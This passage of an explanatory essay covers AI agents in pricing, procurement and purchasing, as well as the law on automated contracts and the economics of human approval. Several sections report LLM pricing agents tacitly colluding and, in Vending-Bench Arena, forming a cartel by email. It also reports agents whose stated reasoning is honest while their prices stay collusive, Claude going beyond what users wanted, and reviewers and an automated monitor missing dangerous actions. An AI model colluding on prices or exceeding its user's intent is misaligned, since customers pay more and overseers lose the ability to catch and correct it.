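- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the prices of competing users.
- It must stop surveying the market for competitors' sensitive information.

The settlement also bars RealPage's software from accepting recommended rents automatically unless the user turns that feature on, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The terms last seven years, though the Justice Department can end them after four, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement, WSOC-TV reports, but the settlement did not end separate lawsuits by states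 and tenants.

The age limit on data makes it harder for a pricing model to detect a rival's price cut. A model can learn from last year's leases how demand changes with the seasons, but not that the building across the street lowered its rents last week. In the earlier formula, the limit reduces *r*, which makes undercutting more attractive.

A rule against pooling confidential data would not have changed Fish and colleagues' experiment, because their agents had no confidential data about each other and no shared adviser. They saw only prices, which shops and airlines have to show their customers anyway. Under such a rule, independent agents could still learn from public prices that cutting their own is unprofitable.

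### What California and New York prohibit

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", which PYMNTS describes as software that two or more people use and that takes in competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The law prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing another company to adopt one. It also makes it easier to bring a civil case. Senate Bill 763 raised the maximum criminal penalty under the state's competition law from $1 million to $6 million, according to Mondaq.

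New York's law goes further, though it covers only rented homes. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025), a landlord's use of pricing software can count as an unlawful agreement even if the landlords never reached an understanding with each other, provided the software performs a coordinating function. A landlord might also violate the law without automatically adopting the recommended rent.

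Suppose that two Californian shops give the same language model their competitors' public prices, and both instances independently learn to avoid price cuts. The model might count as a common pricing algorithm, but California's law wouldn't cover the shops because they have made no agreement and coerced nobody. Federal law has the same gap, since the Sherman Act requires an agreement. New York's law doesn't require a shared understanding, but it doesn't apply to shops.

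More rules are likely. By September 2026, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey had also restricted some pricing practices, according to PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes*. New York lawmakers were considering a broader ban.

### Limiting data and changing the instructions

Keppo and colleagues tested a limit on data by hiding one seller's prices from the other. The average price fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level with the DeepSeek model, and from 57% to 42% above it with GPT-5-mini. They think this supports the RealPage settlement, but the support is indirect because they hid prices that competitors can usually see. Hiding prices from everyone would also make it harder for customers to compare offers.

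The evidence on whether instructions prevent collusion is mixed. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, its price fell to $1.04, just above the $1 cost. No company would keep an instruction that removed nearly all of its margin. When Garra warned DeepSeek-V3.1 that someone was monitoring the market, its average price fell from $1.73 to $1.58, still above the competitive price of $1.47. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied models that chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee's summary, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

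A company can't rely on asking the model either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, the response was no. A merchant could accept that answer in good faith and still end up charging a collusive price.

Changing what the sellers earn worked better. Garra deducted a penalty from their profits that grew the longer they overcharged, and the average price fell to $1.51. Adding a third seller that chose random prices around $1.47 brought it down to $1.33. A third competitor would lower prices in any market, which explains some of that drop, and each result rests on seven runs. Still, it suggests a practical defence for buyers who can't inspect their suppliers' pricing agents. The food company that needs boxes, for example, could invite a new supplier to quote.

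### Monitoring margins

A regulator could look for margins that rise after sellers adopt pricing agents, as the petrol study did. To rule out other causes, such as falling costs, it would have to compare those markets with similar ones where only one seller had adopted an agent. It would also have to watch prices, because overcharging may not show up in profits. Customers of the sellers that used GPT-5 nano paid more than a monopolist would have charged, but this was not visible in the sellers' profits.

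A company has less reason to look for tacit collusion than for pricing errors, because collusion raises its profits. Zillow's pricing errors caused losses that forced it to stop buying homes. A company that wants to check for collusion can run its agent in a simulated market where it knows the competitive price. It should repeat the test with several kinds of rival, because Lee's results depended on which models competed.

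An agent can explain its pricing decisions honestly and still charge more than the competitive price, so reading its reasoning is not enough to establish that its prices are competitive. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models' stated reasons with their actual pricing. With three sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of which competitors it was reacting to, but it still charged more than the competitive price.

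### Why approving each price would not reveal the problem

Suppose both sellers in Fish and colleagues' market charge $1.80, and a manager has to approve one seller's prices. Under the market's demand formula, each seller earns about $32.70 per period. If the manager's seller cut its price to $1.61, it would earn about $36.40 per period until the rival reacted. If both sellers then lowered their prices to the competitive level, each would earn about $22.30 per period.

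The agent recommends staying at $1.80 because a cut could start a price war. The manager checks the figures, finds no mistake and approves. A more careful manager would do the same, because the cut gains $3.70 once and then loses $10.40 every period. The harm falls on customers, whom the manager doesn't represent, and can be seen only by comparing $1.80 with a competitive price that the market has never reached.

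Experienced managers may even prefer such prices. Fish and colleagues cite Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), who found that managers with strong cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills favoured undercutting. Newsday notes that landlords using RealPage did not have to follow its recommendations, but this didn't prevent the lawsuit.

Requiring approval could, as a side effect, make collusion harder to sustain by slowing sellers' reactions to a price cut. In the first example, if a rival needed two periods to react, the undercutting seller would earn 80 twice, and the threshold for *d* would rise from 0.5 to about 0.71. But a company that sets prices daily values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so waiting a day for a manager would make little difference.

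People are more useful for catching explicit agreements. Anyone who read the agents' emails in Vending-Bench Arena could have spotted the cartel on water. A company can require approval before its pricing agent contacts a competitor, or block such contact entirely. Either measure would have prevented that cartel, but not the high prices of the GPT-4 sellers, which never exchanged a message.

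## Legal responsibility for automated contracts and Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and replace officials in deciding public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts. This was more delegation than any of the companies above had attempted. Rama said tenders would become "100% free of corruption", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). More than a year later, Albania had not yet built the system that was supposed to make the tender decisions.

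### What Diella does

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helps people find documents and complete applications. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) lists four procurement tasks the government then planned for it: drafting the description of what the state wants to buy, specifying which firms are eligible, setting price limits, and checking that bidders' documents are complete and valid. A human expert would review each recommendation before it became official. The list does not include choosing the winner, but eligibility rules can decide the winner if they are so narrow that only one firm qualifies.

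By May 2026, Rama was telling reporters that Diella would also review and evaluate the offers. He no longer mentioned an expert at every step, but said that the process would be traceable and that anyone with an objection could have it reviewed manually from the beginning (Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*). This is closer to review by exception than to approval of each action, but the losing bidders would have to identify the exceptions. In November, Rama said that technology would support every part of the process but that people would still make the decisions (Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*).

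All of these descriptions are about the future. Albanian experts had written 450 pages of specifications, to which the World Bank raised no objection, and Rama said in the November speech that the government was ready to start building, so Diella had almost certainly awarded no contracts. The planned system may also be different software from Diella. Alba Brojka of the European Movement in Albania understood from public information that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement (*AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, 2026).

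Reports conflict on when the system was due to start. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was aiming for autumn of the following year, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, but according to an Abc News headline on 7 October 2026, she promised a start "within autumn". The later date is more plausible because nobody had begun to build the system in November.

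Albania's procurement law allows some use of AI. Amendments from 2024 mention AI support for tender drafting, electronic auctions, complaint handling and contract monitoring. Brojka found nothing in them about how the state would monitor an AI system or which institution would be liable for its errors.

### The court ruling and the criminal case

On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament to the presidential decrees behind Diella's appointment. The judges wrote that the use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to the text in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). They dismissed the case because none of the grounds for review applied. The disputed wording set no general rule, the members were not a party to any conflict over powers,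 and Diella, whatever the decrees called it, was not an officeholder whose appointment the court could examine.

The court published its full reasoning in November. It held that the prime minister may set up the platform, but that Diella has no legal personality and exercises no public functions, as Aleksi (2026) reports in *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*. The government therefore won on the basis that Albania legally has no AI minister. If Diella decided a tender alone, the losing bidder could argue that the award was void, much as the US court held that DOGE had no authority to end humanities grants.

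In a second lawsuit, the actor Anila Bisha is seeking €1 million and says the government used her face and voice for the avatar without permission, according to DW. The government denies misusing her likeness.

Prosecutors have been investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. In December 2025, they took action against eight people, and AKSHI's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest (Tirana Times (2025)). Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August 2026, they had charged the two officials and two company owners but indicted nobody. The Supreme Court later replaced the former director's house arrest with a duty to report twice a month and a ban on leaving the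 country. She remained under investigation in October, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK*.

Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, but the allegations still bear on Rama's promise. Nobody can bribe a model, but a corrupt official could still write the eligibility rules it applies, choose its training data or change its instructions. Brojka adds that if some past awards were corrupt, a model trained on them would favour the same firms and make the results look legitimate.

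### Why a losing bidder needs reasons

A public buyer has to explain why it rejected a bid, which a private company usually doesn't. Under the EU rules that Albania is adopting as a candidate for membership, a losing bidder is entitled to know why it lost and what advantages the winning bid had. For larger contracts, the buyer must also wait at least ten days after announcing the result before it signs, so that the loser can challenge the award.

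Suppose a hospital is buying beds and scores each bid with up to 60 points for price and 40 for quality (these figures are invented). The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points, and every other bid gets 60 times the lowest price divided by its own price.

| Bidder | Price | Price points | Quality points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | €500,000 | 60.0 | 30 | 90.0 |
| Second firm | €540,000 | 55.6 | 34 | 89.6 |

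The second firm can check its price points with a calculator, but it needs an explanation to check its quality points, and one more point would have won it the contract. If the model deducted two points for a missing safety certificate that was actually on page 90, the firm would have to know the reason to prove the error. It also needs the real reason, and a language model can later write a plausible justification for almost any score. The buyer therefore needs to record, during the evaluation, what the system reads and how it reaches each score.

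These rules don't prevent software from scoring bids or require a person to approve each award before the buyer announces it, but someone must be able to explain and reverse the award. Rama's manual review could meet much of this requirement if the reviewer sees the whole file and is free to reach a different result.

But a check that starts with a complaint works only if bidders dare to complain. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders, according to IntelliNews. A review of every award, or of a random sample, would not depend on complaints. The 2024 amendments also allow software to freeze a tender after a complaint and unfreeze it again. If the software unfreezes a tender by mistake, the buyer may sign the contract before anyone has considered the complaint.

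### When an automated agreement binds a company

By default, a company is bound by the contracts it uses software to make with other companies, whether or not a person read the terms.

In the United States, this follows from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. New York has its own statute, and federal law contains a similar rule. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions. The term is a little misleading because an agent in law is normally a person or company with duties of its own, while an electronic agent is a tool whose actions count as those of whoever uses it.

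The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national legislation. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract remains valid even if no person reviewed each step. The parties can agree on whose action an automated message counts as. If they don't, it counts as the action of the person who uses the system to send it. The other party may not rely on an automated action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

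Courts have had few chances to apply such ideas. The best-known decision is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with a program that, when market data ran short, fell back on a price of about 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update part of its system, and most of the usual offers disappeared. Quoine's software then forced two customers to buy ether from B2C2 at around 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

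Under Singapore law, one side's mistake can void a contract if the other side knew about it. No person at B2C2 knew about these trades when they happened, so the majority asked what the programmer had known and intended up to that point. It found that he had not written the fallback price to exploit someone's mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for cancelling them. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

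The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, which made the programmer's intentions a fair guide to what the software would do. This reasoning suits fixed negotiating rules like Pactum's much better than it suits a language model, whose reply to an unusual order may not correspond to anything its developers foresaw. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts instead of the programmer's. The manager who deployed the agent and receives its logs is a plausible candidate.

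### An order for ten times too many boxes

Suppose the food company from the first example wants 40,000 boxes printed for Christmas, at €0.42 each. Its agent adds a zero and agrees to buy 400,000. The bill rises from €16,800 to €168,000, and the 360,000 spare boxes, which cost €151,200, are useless after Christmas.

In most US states, the two sides have a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual withdraw from certain errors made while dealing with another party's software, but this doesn't help a company whose own software made the error. If the two sides had agreed on a procedure to detect errors, such as repeating every quantity back, the company can avoid the consequences if it followed the procedure and the supplier didn't, and the supplier would otherwise have caught the error. Without such a procedure, the ordinary law of mistake applies. The company then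 has a fair chance of cancelling if the supplier had reason to know of the mistake, for example because the company had ordered 40,000 boxes every autumn for years.

Under UNCITRAL's template, the order counts as the company's own, and the outcome depends on what each side could expect. The supplier should have suspected an error in an order for ten times the usual quantity. But the company must also show that it could not reasonably have expected the error, which is harder if the agent had misread quantities before and nobody had set a maximum.

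In Singapore, whether the contract is binding depends largely on whether a person at the supplier noticed the mistake. In a 2005 case, buyers had ordered more than 1,600 laser printers at S$66 each from a website that should have listed them at S$3,854. The court held that there was no contract because the buyers knew the price was a mistake. If the box supplier's software accepts every order it has capacity for, without anyone noticing the mistake, *Quoine* suggests that the contract would be binding.

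| Rules | Supplier's software accepts the order unnoticed | A supplier's employee spots the error and keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| US state law | Binding, unless the supplier had reason to know of the mistake | The company can probably cancel |
| UNCITRAL template | Binding, unless the supplier should have known | The supplier can't rely on the order if the company could not have expected the error |
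| Singapore | Probably binding | Probably no contract |

An authority limit that exists only in the company's own settings may not protect the company. A supplier that has filled the agent's orders for a year can reasonably assume that the agent is allowed to place them, and it cannot know about a 60,000-box limit that nobody has told it about. The company can solve this by writing the limit into its contract with the supplier, for instance by agreeing that an order for more than 60,000 boxes is valid only once a named buyer has confirmed it. The supplier would then wait for that confirmation before printing anything.

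### Is a purchasing system high-risk under EU law?

The EU's AI Act imposes its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. These are AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses in areas such as education, employment, policing and access to essential services. The list doesn't include buying goods or scoring public tenders, so an agent that orders cardboard boxes is not high-risk, however much it spends.

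Some purchasing systems could still fall under the Act because of whom they assess. Brojka points to the entry on essential services, which includes evaluating creditworthiness. That entry concerns natural persons, meaning people, not companies, so it doesn't cover an agent that checks a limited company's finances but may cover one that rates a self-employed plumber's credit. The entry on employment includes "access to self-employment", so a system that selects freelance translators may be close enough to recruitment to count. Luna, the agent that hired two shop workers in San Francisco, would have been doing work covered by the employment entry if the shop had been in the EU.

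A system for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepares material that a person then assesses. A system that profiles individuals cannot be exempt. A program that puts freelancers' quotes into a common format would probably qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the freelancers by reliability probably would not.

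Companies that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep logs and monitor the system's performance. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them for listed uses to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, they do not yet apply in December 2026, but a smaller duty does. Since August 2026, providers have had to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty covers a chatbot that negotiates with a supplier's staff.

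### When data protection law helps a sole trader

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers more of these cases, but only for individuals. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

For example, a self-employed courier might earn 70% of her income from one company, whose agent calculates a reliability score from her late deliveries and removes her from its list of carriers without human review. She would probably have a claim, because the agent used data about her and the decision took away most of her income. Losing a single €80 delivery would hardly be significant enough to support a claim. If she worked through a limited company, she would generally lose the protection, although the effect on her would be the same.

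A company may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the courier obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the outcome. So in practice, the rule often leads to a review on request, much like the one Rama promised losing bidders.

The rule may still apply if the company has a person copy the score into a form. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In 2025, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so giving the courier a mathematical formula would not be enough.

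### What Singapore asks of companies that deploy agents

Singapore has addressed agents more directly in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published on 22 January 2026. The framework is not legally binding, but a court or a customer could use it as evidence of what a careful company does.

Under the framework, companies should choose suitable tasks before deploying an agent and limit which tools, data and systems it can reach. They should divide responsibility among their own staff and outside suppliers, and define when a person must approve an action, especially one that is irreversible or has high stakes. They should test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards. The people who work with it should know what it may do and when to step in. Because reviewers come to trust a system that is usually right, companies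 should also check from time to time whether human oversight still works.

For the Christmas boxes, this would mean a checkpoint for unusual quantities, which would add almost no work on normal days. The agent's order for 400,000 boxes would have waited for a buyer's approval, while an order for 42,000 would have gone through. The EU's high-risk duties would not have required this checkpoint because they don't cover box orders. In most commercial purchasing, the pressure to add one comes from the cost of mistakes.

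### Who pays for the mistake

The organisation an AI system acts for is the first to pay for its mistakes. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The same reasoning would apply to an AI purchasing agent that misinforms a supplier.

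The food company's loss depends on how soon it notices the mistake. In many legal systems, a buyer that cancels an order must cover the seller's loss rather than pay the full price. If the supplier has not yet bought the paper and would have made €0.06 on each box, its loss on the 360,000 unwanted boxes is €21,600. Once the supplier has printed them, its loss approaches €151,200.

The company may then try to recover the money from the firm that supplied the agent. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. If the company pays €24,000 a year for the agent, such a clause limits recovery to €24,000, leaving the company €127,200 short if the boxes are already printed. The company also has to show that the supplier broke the contract, which is difficult if the contract states that the model can make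 mistakes and that the customer must check its output.

A buyer with some bargaining power could ask to divide liability differently. The software firm can't know how many Christmas boxes its customer needs, so it has good reason to refuse liability for a wrong quantity. But it fully controls whether its program enforces a limit of 60,000 boxes that the customer has entered. The contract could therefore set a much higher liability cap for losses caused by the software ignoring a limit.

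Insurance covers only part of this risk. General liability policies mostly cover injury to other people and damage to their property, so they would not pay for boxes that a company ordered by mistake. Insurers are also narrowing this cover. In January 2026, Verisk, a US company that drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Some companies do offer specialist policies. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London.

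An insurance policy on an AI agent's performance may still not cover the most expensive errors. For example, a policy might pay out only if more than 1% of the agent's orders are wrong. An agent that gets one of its 1,000 orders wrong in a year has an error rate of 0.1%, so the insurer would owe nothing, even if that order cost €151,200. A buyer should ask whether the payout depends on the number of mistakes or on their cost.

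Consumers in the EU will soon have another way to claim compensation. A new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to private property and some loss of data, but a company can't use the directive to recover the cost of a bad purchase, such as ordering too many boxes.

### A name on the decision

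Many people conclude that a named person must stay responsible for each decision, because software has no money and can't be fired or imprisoned. A losing bidder or a supplier needs somebody to write to, and an official who may have to answer for an award has a reason to read the file. Having a named person also helps investigators. Prosecutors in Tirana can question the people who signed AKSHI's tenders, but if an award were attributed to a model, they would first have to find out who had controlled its inputs.

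But naming a responsible person protects nobody if that person lacks the time, information or power to refuse. Some VA staff lacked the time, and the acting chairman of the NEH lacked the power. A signature given in such conditions can even do harm, because it lets everyone else assume that somebody has checked. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash.

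The reply is right about signatures, but named people should still be responsible for the things they can control. A purchasing manager can't vouch for each of 1,000 orders, but can answer for setting a limit of 60,000 boxes, for testing the agent and for how quickly the company stops it after an error. When a losing bidder contests an award, the bidder also needs a person who can review that decision and change it.

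Albania has not yet named a suitable person for either role. According to Tirana Times, the decree that appointed Rama as prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella. This makes him politically accountable if the project fails, but he won't review individual bids for hospital beds. Most of the ministries' tenders now go through a specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator. An official there who could open the full file, delay the signature and overturn a score would help the second firm more than any minister, human or AI.

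## How much evidence would justify removing human approval

A company pays for human approval on every order but benefits only when the reviewer catches a mistake. It can therefore estimate what approval is worth and how much testing an agent needs before it acts alone. In an invented example, a bus company's agent prepares 12,000 orders a year for spare parts and workshop supplies, each worth less than $1,000. A buyer approves every order, and the company is considering whether to end these approvals.

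### When approval is worth its cost

Approval pays for itself when:

- error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review

The buyer costs $40 an hour and spends nine minutes reviewing each order, so each review costs $6. Suppose 1% of the agent's orders contain an error and the buyer catches 60% of them. Reviewing 1,000 orders would cost $6,000 and prevent six errors, or $1,000 per error prevented. Human approval therefore saves money only if the average prevented error would have cost more than $1,000.

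Review also has less visible costs. Waiting for the buyer delays repairs, which costs the company an average of $2 an order. The buyer also wrongly rejects one correct order in 200. If each wrong rejection costs $200, that adds about $1 an order. The full cost of a review is then $9, which raises the break-even loss to $1,500.

At an error rate of 1%, the agent makes 120 errors a year. Suppose 118 of them are minor, such as a filter in the wrong size, and cost $150 each. The other two involve brake or steering parts and cost $50,000 each, because the company has to take buses off the road. The average loss per error is $981, so having a person approve every order isn't worth the money. But an error in a brake or steering order costs far more than that average.

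| | Ordinary orders | Brake and steering parts |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a year | 11,400 | 600 |
| Errors a year | 118 | 2 |
| Loss per error | $150 | $50,000 |
| Cost of approving all of them | $102,600 | $5,400 |
| Loss prevented if the buyer catches 60% | $10,620 | $60,000 |

On these figures, the company should stop approving ordinary orders and keep approving brake and steering parts.

### How many errors reviewers catch

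The bus company only assumed that its buyer catches 60% of errors, but an older experiment found a similar rate. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, in which people had an automated aid that sometimes failed to warn them of a problem. They missed 41% of those problems and caught the other 59%, while people without the aid missed only 3%.

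According to MIT Sloan, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It did better where people outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people. The latter result matters most for approval, because adding a person to a better system lowered its accuracy. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved anything like a current agent.

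Newer evidence comes mainly from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes an experiment by Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers. In each tester's Claude Code session, researchers replaced one routine request with a request to run an openly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests.

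At an error rate of 1% and a review cost of $9, these shares change the break-even loss considerably.

| Share of errors caught | Where the figure comes from | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | The bus company's assumption | $1,500 |
| 17% | Testers early in a session | $5,300 |
| 13.6% | All testers | $6,600 |
| 5% | Testers after more than 50 requests | $18,000 |

A parts buyer might do better than the testers, who had little to lose in an isolated test environment. The buyer also knows what brake pads look like on an order form, while a dangerous command may be harder to recognise. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment while it was making an automated check the default in place of manual approval. The decline over a session still matters for the bus company, whose buyer approves about 50 orders a day. If the buyer caught only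 5% of errors, requiring approval for even the brake and steering orders would cost slightly more than it saved.

Approval rates are weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's individual requests but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so approving them was correct, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another method. Changes in the same reviewers' behaviour are stronger evidence. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Better agents could explain part of that, since good code needs fewer comments.

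Experienced users may also supervise an agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they were watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. A programmer can also undo most of what Claude Code did before the interruption, whereas a buyer who notices a bad order an hour later depends on the supplier to cancel it.

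A second model could replace the human reviewer. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and fatigue didn't affect it. Real mistakes were harder to catch than planted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

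The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. This would have helped Seymour Cash refuse Claudius's requests on behalf of its customers. It wouldn't catch an order for a brake pad that doesn't fit the bus, because the buyer did ask for brake pads and only the parts catalogue shows the mistake.

The bus company can measure how often its own buyer catches wrong orders by adding 100 deliberately wrong ones to the queue over a few months. These orders should resemble the agent's real mistakes, and the ordering system must cancel any that the buyer approves. If the buyer catches 60 of the 100, the buyer's true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%.

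### How many orders to test

Dividing the cost of a review by the share caught and the loss per error gives the error rate above which approval pays:

- Ordinary orders: $9 ÷ (60% × $150) = 10%
- Brake and steering parts: $9 ÷ (60% × $50,000) = 0.03%

Few companies would want an agent that gets one order in ten wrong. But at that error rate, paying a buyer to check every order costs too much when each mistake costs $150, so the company would do better to improve the agent or stop using it.

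A test can show that the error rate is below such a limit, but not that it is zero. If an agent makes errors in 0.1% of its decisions, the chance that 3,000 independent decisions contain no error is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So if a test of 3,000 decisions finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. If the test finds one error, the company needs about 4,750 decisions in total to reach the same conclusion. For other limits, the number of error-free decisions needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the limit.

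For ordinary orders, 30 error-free decisions would be enough evidence to end human approval, and the company could gather them within weeks. The agent is unlikely to need a perfect record. If the company checks 300 independent orders and finds three errors, the error rate is below about 2.6%, well under the limit. For brake and steering parts, the company would need 10,000 error-free orders, which at 600 a year would take almost 17 years, too long for testing to justify ending approval.

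These numbers assume that each order is a separate test of the agent. In practice, the agent handles a day's 50 orders together, using the same catalogue and stock files. An outdated file can spoil many of them at once, much as the VA's tool repeated its $34 million error across 1,100 contracts. Suppose that the errors within a day have a correlation of 0.2, which means that when one order is wrong, each of the others that day has about a 20% chance of being wrong too. Statisticians then convert the orders into an equivalent number of independent ones:

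- Independent equivalent = number of orders ÷ (1 + (orders per group − 1) × correlation)
- 3,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 3,000 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 280

A test of 3,000 orders with no errors then shows only that the error rate is below about 1.1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the company would need 32,400 orders without an error, which would take 2.7 years. These figures are approximate, and the company has to estimate the correlation between errors from how its own errors cluster.

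Checking a few orders on many days is more efficient than checking every order on a few days. If the company checked all 12,000 orders in a year of 240 working days, it would learn as much as from 1,110 independent orders. If it checked five a day, or 1,200 in total, it would learn as much as from about 670, which is 60% of the information from a tenth of the checks.

How carefully people check the orders matters as much as how many they check. If checkers notice only 60% of errors and find none in 3,000 independent orders, the test puts the true error rate below 0.17% instead of 0.1%. If they are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the limit rises to 0.74%. The company therefore shouldn't count its buyer's everyday approvals as test results. Someone needs time to compare each sampled order with the vehicle records and the catalogue. At half an hour each, 1,200 careful checks would cost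 $24,000.

### Rare large losses

An average error rate is also a poor measure of the errors that matter most. The bus company's two brake or steering errors account for $100,000 of its $117,700 annual loss. If it tests a random quarter of the year's orders, there is a 56% chance (75% × 75%) that the sample includes neither error. In that case, the company would probably conclude that errors cost $150 each.

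Anthropic's study of agents shows the same problem on a larger scale. Of nearly a million actions sampled from customers' agents, about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared irreversible. The figure doesn't show whether these were unwanted emails or large payments, and Anthropic warns that such averages can hide the riskiest uses. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether people reviewed them afterwards.

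A company has to look for large losses directly. It can ask mechanics which wrong part would do the most damage, review past accidents and near misses, and give the agent test orders based on those cases. This doesn't produce a reliable probability of a large loss, but it helps the company decide which orders the agent shouldn't handle. The company should also check whether small errors could add up to a large loss. An agent that orders the same $900 part 200 times spends $180,000 without exceeding a $1,000 limit per order.

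### When old evidence stops counting

Test results describe one model working with one set of instructions and suppliers. A newer model may make different mistakes or, like Claude Opus 4.8 in the vending test, do worse overall. Changing the instructions can also cause new mistakes. If the bus company tells its agent to stop ordering expensive branded filters, the agent may start choosing cheap ones that don't fit.

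The company can reduce the work of retesting by keeping several hundred old orders with known correct answers. When the model or prompt changes, the company runs the old and new versions on these orders. If the two agree on 480 out of 500, people need to examine only the other 20 to find out which version does better. Both versions can give the same wrong answer, but the company already knows how the old version did on these orders.

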